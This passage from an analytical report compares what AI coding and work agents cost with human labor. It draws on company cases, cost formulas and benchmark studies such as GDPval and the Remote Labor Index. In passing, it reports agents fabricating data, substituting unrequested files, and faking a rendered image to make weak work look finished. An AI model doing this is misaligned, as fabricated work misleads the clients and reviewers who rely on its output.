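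Uber's managers worried less about how much they were spending than about what they were getting for it. In May, its president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on the *Rapid Response* podcast that he could not connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against headcount, according to the engineering institution IET. He did not say whether tokens or staff gave better value.

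Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that Uber had also limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month on each AI coding tool. The cap covers only agentic coding software and is fairly generous. At November's list prices, $1,500 would pay for 176 of the 100-step sessions on Fable 5.2, or about eight every working day. An engineer who had been spending $2,000 a month could continue to do so by switching to Cursor after reaching the limit in Claude Code.

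In August, Naga said on X that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while paying less per token, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Naga credited better caching, a change in the default model, efficiency tests of new models, and a display that shows engineers their hourly costs. His account is plausible because these measures directly address the causes of a large token bill.

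But he did not say whether Uber was using more or less compute in total. If four times as many people use AI, the cost per person has to fall by 75% to keep the bill the same. Nearly all engineers were already using AI tools in the spring, so many of the new users probably worked in other departments and used them more lightly. Naga also said that the savings had not come from restricting access. More people could indeed use the tools, but by then each had a spending limit.

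### Microsoft

In May, The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its internal licenses for Claude Code. The company had opened the tool to thousands of developers, project managers, designers and other staff about six months earlier, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026). The cancellations affected the Experiences and Devices team, which is responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365. Its developers were to move to GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar agent made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

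Microsoft's official reason was to standardize on one tool. The Decoder reported that, according to The Verge's sources, saving money before the fiscal year ended on 30 June was also a major reason. Both explanations could easily be true. Staff had preferred Claude Code, which had some features that Copilot CLI still lacked, so the move put pressure on GitHub to improve its product.

Microsoft's decision doesn't support the headline of Angelo's article, which said that using AI was more expensive than paying human employees. The company replaced one AI tool with another and did not give the work back to people. It may not have reduced the amount of AI its developers used. When they use Copilot CLI, more of the money stays within Microsoft, which would be a good reason to switch even if both tools used the same number of tokens. The coverage gave neither the number of licenses nor their cost,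 so it is impossible to compare the bill with the developers' pay.

### Swan AI

Swan AI is the only one of the three companies known to have had an AI bill that was large compared with its payroll. Its chief executive, Bar-Joseph, wrote in his LinkedIn post about the $113,000 bill for one month that Swan was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount", a line Axios quoted.

At that rate, Swan would spend about $1.36 million a year on Anthropic's models. The median US software engineer earns $190,100 in salary, stock and bonuses, according to the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, so the same money would pay for about seven more engineers. Swan saves money only if its agents do more work than those seven engineers would.

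One month's bill may also not be typical of the year. Part of it could be for AI that serves Swan's customers. That part would grow with sales, and comparing it with the pay of four people would make little sense.

### Huang's case for spending more

Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks companies should worry when their engineers use too few tokens. In March 2026, he said on an episode of the *All-In* podcast recorded at Nvidia's GTC conference that he would "go ape" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used only $5,000 of tokens. He would be "deeply alarmed" if the figure were under $250,000, The Decoder reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*.

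He compared an engineer who avoids AI to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil instead of design software. The comparison has some force, because a tool that makes a $500,000-a-year engineer much more productive can be worth a great deal. Spending $250,000 on tokens for that engineer is better than hiring half of another one if it raises the engineer's output by more than 50%. Spending $5,000 has to raise output by only 1%, so an engineer who spends that little may well be missing cheap improvements.

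At Fable 5.2's prices, $250,000 would pay for about 29,000 of the 100-step sessions, or 117 every working day. Nobody could follow that many closely, so to spend that much, the engineer would have to leave most of the work to teams of agents.

Nvidia appears to have had a lower target. The interviewers asked whether it was spending around $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, and Huang answered "We're trying to", according to Buntz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*. That would give 8,000 engineers $250,000 each, but it is $500 million a quarter, about a seventh of the $3.6 billion that Nvidia probably spent on research pay in the quarter to July 2026. Even for an engineer who met Huang's target, Nvidia would spend twice as much on pay as on tokens. AI tools alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Catanzaro's team spends far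 more on compute than on people.

Huang's rule would also be expensive for ordinary employers. Buntz applied it to the median US engineer and got a token budget of $95,000 a year. He wrongly claimed that a company paying a $130,000 base salary would then spend more on tokens than on the engineer. Even so, few companies could add $95,000 to the cost of each engineer without a clear return.

Huang has an interest in companies using more AI, because AI providers run most of their models on Nvidia's chips. Buntz estimated that about 150,000 US engineers earn $500,000 or more. If each used $250,000 of tokens a year, AI companies would take in another $37.5 billion annually and spend much of it on more chips. Nvidia already spends money to encourage this demand. It has committed up to $32 billion under agreements with specialist cloud companies and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for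 land, power and buildings at an Ohio data center campus, according to Jacobides (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*.

His interest doesn't make him wrong, since Nvidia would also be paying for its own engineers' tokens. A more serious problem is that he measures engineers' spending rather than their output. A company buys chip design software because it needs chips, and no sensible manager would judge designers by their software bill. Uber made the same mistake with its leaderboards, and Macdonald could not say what the company had gained.

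Counting code doesn't solve the problem either. Jacobides describes a study by Hao He and colleagues of 802 developers at one software company. After the company introduced AI tools, each active developer proposed roughly twice as many code changes, and each reviewer's workload also roughly doubled. Automated checks came to cover more of the changes than human reviewers did. A company that paid for the tools would still need to know whether its product had improved.

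### How unusual these bills are

The known cases vary widely. The table shows what each would cost per person in a month, with paddo's ten days extended to thirty.

| Case | People | Period and amount | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan AI | 4 | $113,000 in one month | $28,250 |
| Huang's minimum | One engineer on $500,000 | $250,000 a year | $20,800 |
| Paddo | 1 | About $3,700 in ten days, at list prices | $11,000 |
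| Uber, heavy users | Unknown share of 5,000 engineers | Early 2026, total unknown | $2,000 |
| Uber, spending cap | All employees | In force by June 2026 | Up to $1,500 per tool |
| Microsoft | Thousands | About six months, total unknown | Unknown |

The median salary of a US software developer was $130,160 in May 2024, or about $10,800 a month. Swan's bill per person was 2.6 times that. Paddo's use of AI, if it continued at the same rate, would cost about as much as the salary at list prices, which subscribers don't pay. Uber's heavy users cost less than a fifth of that salary.

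Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how far most developers' spending is from the top of the table. It was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. Around 4.4 million people work in software engineering in the United States, according to industry estimates that Buntz collected. If all of Anthropic's revenue had come from them, they would have spent an average of about $1,290 a month each, less than Uber allows for a single tool. With the government's narrower count of 1.79 million software developers, the average would be about $3,170.

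The true averages must be much lower, because Anthropic also sells to people in other countries and occupations, and to companies that build its models into their own products. Spending on OpenAI's and Google's models would add to the total, but that spending would have to be many times larger than spending on Anthropic's for the average developer to come close to Swan's $28,250.

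## When AI is cheaper than a person for the same task

Swan AI's monthly bill per person was 2.6 times a typical developer's salary, but its agents may still have done each job for less than an employee would have cost. To find out, a company has to compare everything it spends to get one usable piece of work from AI, including discarded attempts, with the cost of a person doing the same work.

### The cost of one accepted result

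Suppose each attempt by an agent costs a, reviewing the attempt costs r, and the attempt passes review with probability p. If the company reruns the agent after every failure, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

cost per accepted result = (a + r) ÷ p

The person's cost is the number of hours the task takes, multiplied by what the employee costs per hour, including benefits and employer taxes.

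For example, a task that takes an employee two hours at $80 an hour costs $160. If an agent does it instead, each attempt costs $6, a little less than the 100-step coding session on Fable 5.2, plus $20 for a colleague's 15-minute review. If half the attempts pass, each accepted result costs $26 ÷ 0.5 = $52, about a third of the employee's cost. If only one in ten passes, each accepted result costs $260, and the employee is cheaper.

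Review costs more than three times as much as the run, so cheaper tokens have a limited effect on the total cost. Cutting the price of the run by 90% lowers the total from $52 to about $41, while halving the review time lowers it to $32.

A company may not want to keep retrying. If a person does the task after one failed attempt, the expected cost is:

a + r + (1 − p) × cost of the person

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, includes an estimate of this kind, in which an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. In the example, the agent is worth trying if p × $160 is more than $26, so p must exceed about 16%. Retrying until an attempt passes has the same break-even point, but saves more when p is above it.

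| Chance of passing | Retry until one passes | The same, with the run 90% cheaper | One attempt, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $260 | $206 | $170 |
| 25% | $104 | $82 | $146 |
| 50% | $52 | $41 | $106 |
| 90% | $29 | $23 | $42 |

### What the formula assumes

The first formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a second try is as likely to pass as the first. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption when it divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of a correct answer. In practice, an agent often fails because the task is too hard for it or the instructions leave something out, and then it will probably fail again.

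Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of a company's tasks and never at the other half. Its pass rate is still 50%, but retrying a failed task is useless. If the company allows up to three attempts before giving the task to a person, it spends an average of $132 per task. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, the same policy would cost about $66 per task. A company can find out which case applies by recording how often second attempts succeed.

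The formula also assigns no value to a failed attempt. If a person could fix a failed draft in half an hour, one attempt followed by repairs would cost $26 + 0.5 × $40 = $46, which is less than retrying. But repairs can take longer than expected. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved. The share among junior engineers was 17%, perhaps because they noticed fewer problems.

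The pass rate should be the share of work that the company's own reviewers accept. Nolan also cites a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that passed a prominent automated test. An agent that scored 50% on such a test might therefore have a true pass rate of 25%, which would double the cost in the example to $104.

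People make mistakes too, but Erol and colleagues assume a qualified expert is almost always right, so they count only the expert's pay. If a company spent $20 reviewing each employee's work and had to have a tenth of it redone from scratch, the person would cost $200 ($180 ÷ 0.9) instead of $160.

Some costs come before the first attempt. Spending 15 minutes writing instructions adds $20 to a task, and the company may have to connect the agent to its systems and write automatic tests. If that setup costs $10,000 and each accepted result saves $108, the company needs 93 accepted results to recover the money. Even then, it saves cash only if it employs fewer people or puts the freed hours to good use.

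### How much checking is worth paying for

Review takes up most of the cost in the example, so it is tempting to do less of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking pays for itself. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the time saved by catching it, comes to more than a minute. Checking stops being worthwhile altogether when the share of drafts with an error falls below:

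q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error, c is the number of minutes lost if an error gets through, and R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error that is caught. In Lijo's example, these are 5, 600 and 10, so the threshold q† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When the actual error rate q is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q†). That gives about 20 minutes for an agent that is wrong half the time, 12 minutes at 10% and less than a minute at 1%.

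A better agent therefore saves money on both retries and review. But customers may not see fewer errors, because a reviewer who follows this rule checks less as the agent improves. In Lijo's model, the share of results that still contain an error after review stays at about 0.85% until the agent is good enough to need no checking. The figures depend on how quickly checking finds errors, which varies with the kind of work.

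Trusting an agent too much can cost far more than running it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the extra errors turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. At $80 an hour, that is about $45 per task, over seven times the price of the agent run.

Having another AI do the review would be cheap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that 270 reviews of code changes cost $23.30 with Claude Opus, about 9 cents each, and $1.23 with the smaller Haiku, about half a cent each. These prices exclude the cloud computers that ran the reviews. If an Opus reviewer perfectly separated good attempts from bad ones, a person would have to review only the good ones, and an accepted result in the example would cost about $32 instead of $52.

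AI reviewers can also check a draft too little, though. Lijo had an AI model check figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

### The cost of errors that review misses

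Adding set-up and missed errors gives the full cost:

cost per accepted result = (a + r) ÷ p + S ÷ N + e × c

S is the set-up cost and N is the number of accepted results that share it. The last term is the expected loss from missed errors, where e is the share of accepted results that contain an error and c is now the cost of each error in dollars. Since people also make errors, only the difference between the two error rates counts against AI. If AI work in the example had two more serious errors per 100 accepted results than human work, it would still be cheaper if each error cost less than $108 ÷ 0.02 = $5,400.

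Some errors cost much more than that. Rogelberg mentioned an engineer who said an AI agent had destroyed his database and network because of "overuse". The engineer was Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) blames relying on the agent too heavily, which is a different problem from using it too much.

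On the night of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised against adding the site to the setup that already ran his course platform, but he did so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Both the site and the platform depended on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of what exists. The record was on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything.

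Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record over and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's record now listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything on the record with a single command, and Grigorev let it. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups.

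Amazon still had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it after 24 hours. To get faster help, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev had seen the command and thought it made sense. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he did not blame Claude and did not want to go back to working without AI, because it saved so much time. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, so each task takes longer to review. He also keeps backups that Terraform can't delete, so another mistake would do less damage.

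We can't tell from one accident how often agents do this kind of damage, but the rate matters. A $50,000 accident adds an average of $5 to the cost of each task if it happens once in 10,000 tasks, but $50 if it happens once in 1,000, which nearly doubles the cost in the example.

### How the MIT study compared AI with wages

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the MIT study that Fortune cited in support of Catanzaro, examined which visual tasks US businesses could automate for less than they pay workers to do them. The researchers considered computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images, and assumed that each company would adapt an existing model to its own task.

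A small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, illustrates the problem. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating it could save about $14,000 a year. A camera and a trained model might do the job, but would cost far more than that to develop and maintain.

To find such tasks across the economy, the researchers used O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. They picked out 190 work activities that computer vision might replace, such as inspecting items for damage, and reviewed the 1,922 related task descriptions by hand. That left 414 vision tasks in non-farm businesses.

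They then surveyed people who knew the jobs, asking how accurate a worker had to be at each task. They received an average of nine responses per task. Higher accuracy requires more training data, so they used the answers to estimate how much data each system would need and what the data and training would cost.

Engineering was a large additional cost. Based on a single earlier case study, the researchers assumed every system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over the five years they expected a system to last, that comes to about $2.9 million at their 5% discount rate. They compared each system's total cost with five years of pay and benefits for the time workers spent on the task. On these assumptions, a bakery would need about 150 bakers for the labor savings to cover the engineering cost alone.

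### What the 23% measures

Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks worth automating account for 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks. Vision tasks make up only 1.6% of all pay in US non-farm businesses, so the ones worth automating make up about 0.4% of all pay.

They also found that 36% of jobs included at least one vision task and 8% included at least one worth automating, which is again about 23% of the exposed jobs. But having one such task doesn't mean AI could replace the whole job.

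Rogelberg wrote that automation was viable in 23% of "roles where vision is a primary part of the work", and that people were cheaper in the other 77%. This is wrong because the study measured tasks within jobs, and vision tasks made up only 2% to 30% of any occupation. MIT's own publicity had already grouped tasks and jobs together. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024) said AI would displace only a quarter of "potential tasks–and jobs" in the near term.

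The result depended heavily on how many workers could share one system. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the entire economy, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of vision-task pay. The researchers doubted this would happen soon, because companies would have to share data and agree to use the same systems.

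Lowering costs raised the share more slowly. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it rose from 23% to 49%. If system costs halved every year, automation would become worthwhile for half of vision tasks by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, automation would still be worthwhile for less than half of those tasks in 2042.

### Why the study says little about AI agents in 2026

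The study only weakly supports Fortune's claim because computing was a small part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that running a vision system would cost at most about 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaced. People were usually cheaper because a custom system was expensive to build, whereas Catanzaro was talking about the cost of computing.

A company that uses a language-model agent has nearly the opposite costs. It can start with little or no engineering but pays for tokens and review on every task. The AI provider spreads the cost of developing the model over all its customers, which is closer to the study's economy-wide case than to its 23% case. The 88% may not apply to agents, though, because the study covered only visual tasks and did not include the cost of people checking each result.

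The researchers expected their general approach to work for language models too, though they noted that these adapt more easily to new tasks than vision models do. They thought many companies would still need to train a model on specialized information, such as details of their products. In 2026, an agent can often read that information during the task instead, so some of the set-up cost moves to the token bill.

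Their method is still useful for deciding whether to automate a particular task. A company should count the full cost of employing people, find out how accurate the work has to be, and spread setup costs over the number of times it will use the system. An agent that needs $10,000 of preparation could be worth the money for a large insurer but not for a small one.

### Later work by the same group

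Several of the researchers have since dropped the assumption that AI must do all of a task or none of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models companies that choose how accurate a vision system to build and have people do whatever it can't. Raising accuracy becomes steadily more expensive, so it is often cheapest to stop before the system can do everything.

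For companies building their own systems, Li and colleagues found automation worthwhile for 10.8% of vision-task pay, with 2.4% from full automation and 8.4% from partial automation. With one system shared across the economy, the total rose to 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. The researchers changed their model and updated their data between the two studies, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% does not show that AI became more expensive.

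The group has also studied language models directly, though without comparing their cost with wages. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The workers considered 60% of the output good enough to use without edits, and 27% of it better than an average worker's. At a 60% pass rate, each accepted result in the example would cost about $43.

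That rate covers 41 models of different ages and sizes, and only tasks on which the researchers expected AI to save time. It fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for tasks that took a person ten times as long. If that holds for a company's own work, agents could save the most money on long tasks, provided the cost of running them and reviewing their work doesn't grow much faster than the cost of the person's time.

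## What AI agents have cost in tests against human workers

Several research groups have given AI and people the same work and compared the costs. In most of these tests, running the AI cost less than a tenth as much as paying the person. AI became more expensive mainly when it failed so often that checking and redoing its work cost more than using it saved.

### OpenAI's test of professional work

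To build *GDPval*, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations, including editors, social workers and real estate brokers, write tasks based on their own jobs. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI used 220 of the tasks to compare costs. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

A professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, which OpenAI valued at $361 using median wages. Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less, and was 90 times faster. But an expert then took 109 minutes to review the result, at a cost of $86, and preferred GPT-5's work only 39.0% of the time.

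The table uses these figures to calculate the cost of trying once and turning to an expert if the attempt fails, and the cost of retrying until an attempt passes. The professional alone costs $361.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Cost of one run | One attempt, then an expert | Retry until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
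| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

Having GPT-5 attempt a task once before turning to an expert saves 15%, far less than the figure of 474 times cheaper suggests. The model's price has almost no effect on the total, which would have fallen only from $307 to $306 if GPT-5 had been free. GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that cost more than a professional, because experts had to redo seven-eighths of its work.

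The retry figures are less reliable because OpenAI calculated them from the share of first attempts that won and assumed that later attempts would win just as often.

OpenAI's method may well understate the savings from a single attempt. It counts work that loses the comparison as useless, but a company can often use work that is a little worse than an expert's. OpenAI asked more experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a company accepted everything else, about 82% of GPT-5's attempts would pass, and the cost per task would fall to about $151. Review might also be quicker in practice. The graders were new to each task and had at least two pieces of work to compare, whereas a manager who assigned the task would already know the requirements.

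Other omissions favor AI. OpenAI did not count the time it takes to write clear instructions, and its tasks came with unusually good instructions. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. OpenAI also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or 1.8% of all its attempts. If review caught nine in ten of these mistakes and each one it missed cost $10,000, they would add about $18 to the average task.

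*GDPval* gives costs only for OpenAI's own models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, but the paper gives no cost for it because the Claude app did not show how many tokens the model used.

Newer models have done much better, and the best one in the benchmark's updated results won or tied about 74% of comparisons. Suppose a run of such a model cost $8.52, the price of the 100-step session on Fable 5.2, and review still cost $86. Trying the model once, then having an expert do the task if necessary, would cost about $188 per task. That is roughly half the cost of using the expert alone, even though the run is eleven times as expensive as GPT-5's.

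### Agents and freelancers on sixteen tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents worked and what they produced. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. For each task they hired three people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI.

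The researchers gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands, an open-source agent that they ran separately with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Automatic checks scored the work at several stages, so an agent could earn credit for a partly finished task.

The agents were 88.3% to 96.6% faster than an average human worker and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. A job that cost $100 with a person would cost $3.80 to $9.60 with an agent.

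But the agents' work was worse, and it sometimes looked better than it was. Some agents made up data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read a file they had been given, so they searched for and used a different one. A reviewer can miss such errors unless they trace the figures back to the original files, which takes time. On the $100 job, a $90 saving would pay for a little over an hour of checking and repairs at $80 an hour.

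The freelancers worked 24.3% more efficiently when they used AI for parts of their usual process. But when they had AI do the work for them, they were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results.

These findings are compatible with agents costing 90% less, because that figure counts only the cost of producing a result, whatever its quality, while the freelancers' time includes making the result usable. An employer has to pay for both, so the freelancers' experience is probably a better guide to the savings. The study was small, though, and the agents date from 2025, so newer ones may need less correction.

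### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had previously done most of these projects for clients. They reported an average cost of $633 and 28.9 hours of work per project, though half of the projects cost $200 or less. The averages work out to about $22 an hour, compared with $54 in OpenAI's test, so AI has to be cheaper to compete.

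Three people compared each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

When the researchers published their first results in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had completed six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the projects' total value ($1,720 of $143,991). The most common problem across the agents was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of their work. More than a third of the work was incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

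By July 2026, the best result had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported an earlier score of 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained that this score covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model, Claude Fable 5, before the testers finished.

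The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a GPU. A second agent criticized the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

These limits allow an estimate of the most a client would pay to try an agent first and hire a freelancer if it failed. The table assumes that agents are equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, and it leaves out the time the client spends reviewing the work. Hiring the freelancer without trying an agent first costs $633.

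| Model | Projects completed | Spending limit | Average saving on freelancers | Total cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $683 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $630 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $643 |

Fable 5 completed the most projects but would be the most expensive to try if it always spent its full $150 limit. Actual costs were lower because the testers set the limits high enough for most runs to finish without reaching them. Trying Fable 5 first would save money if the average run and review together cost less than $100. That threshold would be lower if successes were still concentrated in cheaper projects, as they were in 2025.

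A client could do much better by choosing projects carefully. In the 2025 tests, agents did best at sound editing, making images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. If Fable 5 succeeded at half of the projects a client gave it, the total would be at most $466 per project of average price. But on a $100 project, a run that cost the full $150 would lose money even if it succeeded.

The client also has to judge whether the work is good. Judges in the 2025 tests took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with the freelancer's version, which a real client would not have.

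An AI judge would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that the one it built passed far too many projects by new models. It passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges passed 8.3%. The human judges had therefore rejected at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software.

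Re-reading text with Fable 5.2, which came out after these tests, costs a fifth of what it did with Fable 5, so the same projects should now cost less to attempt. But the test leaves out some of the work that employees do, and even a much higher score would not change that. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both this test and OpenAI's are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what a client wants or agree a plan with colleagues first. If a person still has to do that before an agent can start, that person's time is part of the cost of using AI.

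### Why agents can become expensive on long tasks

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, this horizon has grown from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

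In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were completing longer tasks by spending more for each hour the work would take a human. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, grows as its budget per task increases. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

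At their most efficient budgets, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents for each hour of human work, and o3, the most expensive, cost $40. A larger budget at first gives the agent enough tokens to finish longer tasks. Eventually most of the extra money goes to tasks that the agent can't do however long it tries, so the time horizon barely increases.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The budget per task rose 24-fold, from about $10 to $240, although the tasks were less than three times as long. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as the engineer and still failed half the time. The hourly cost of o3 reached $350.

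Ord found "moderate evidence" that agents' hourly costs were rising exponentially as they took on longer tasks. He was cautious about the figures for the OpenAI models because METR had estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an older and more expensive model. The true costs could be several times lower.

METR's records of individual runs also suggest that AI agents cost much less than people. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For leading models in early 2026, successful runs on tasks near their time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share had not risen as the models improved.

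The difference arises mainly because Ord divided a model's budget by its time horizon. The time horizon depends partly on the model's occasional successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough to pay for those too. For GPT-5, Ord's calculation is roughly like dividing the price of a four-hour task by an hour and a half.

Ord's figures help estimate the cost of getting the best possible performance from a model. The individual runs are more relevant to an employer with ordinary tasks, because the employer can stop any run that becomes too expensive. Even when runs were limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task agents could complete doubled about every three months.

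However, the 3% figure understates the full cost. It leaves out failed runs and review, and agents probably succeed more often at the tasks that are cheapest for them. The costs are also rough estimates because METR recorded only the total number of tokens, not how many were input or output.

Failures can make long tasks expensive even if each run is cheap. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, modeled what happens if an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in the length of the task. She revised the model a day later after a comment from Ord, but the basic idea is simple. If h is the time horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2^(t ÷ h), so:

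AI cost per success ÷ human cost = (f + g) × 2^(t ÷ h)

Here f is the cost of one run and g is the cost of reviewing it, both as a share of the cost of having a person do the task. The table uses a 12-hour time horizon and f = 3%.

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success | AI cost without review | AI cost if review costs 10% of the human price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 3% of human cost | 14% |
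| 12 hours | 50% | 6% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 12% | 52% |
| 36 hours | 12.5% | 24% | 104% |
| 60 hours | 3% | 96% | 416% |

With review, AI becomes more expensive than a person on tasks of about 35 hours. Halving the price of each run would raise that threshold to only about 37 hours, while doubling the agent's time horizon would raise it to about 71. Stakenborg therefore argued that an agent's reliability matters much more than its price.

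Her assumption fits some kinds of work better than others. GPT-5 and other models in OpenAI's test did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But in the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, were too hard for the agents, while the agents could finish some long coding jobs in minutes. Mertens and colleagues also found only a small decline with length on text-based tasks. For work like that, long tasks can be the best ones to give to AI, because a person's pay rises with every hour while the agent's chance of success hardly changes.

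A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* made a different objection, that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. That is a good reason to pay more for an agent that can do long tasks, particularly if few people can do them. But an employer who can hire an engineer for $120 an hour can get the same work at that rate, however valuable it is.

### Research with expensive experiments

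In AI research, an agent's tokens may be a small part of the cost, because the agent also has to run experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two tests from July 2026 in which researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

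Epoch AI reported a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

An agent with poor judgment can cost more than a well-paid researcher in work like this, even if running it costs almost nothing. Suppose a researcher who costs $200 an hour spends 20 hours on a problem and solves it with three experiments at $5,000 each. The total is $19,000, including $4,000 in pay. An agent that uses $100 of tokens but needs ten experiments would cost $50,100. The agent would save money only if it needed three experiments or fewer.

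The two tests do not show whether people would have spent less on experiments. Human researchers, including Catanzaro's team, also try many ideas that fail, and a fair comparison would have to include the cost of those failures.

### Which results support Fortune's headline

The table lists the main results. The "one attempt" rows include the cost of having an expert or freelancer redo the work when the AI fails.

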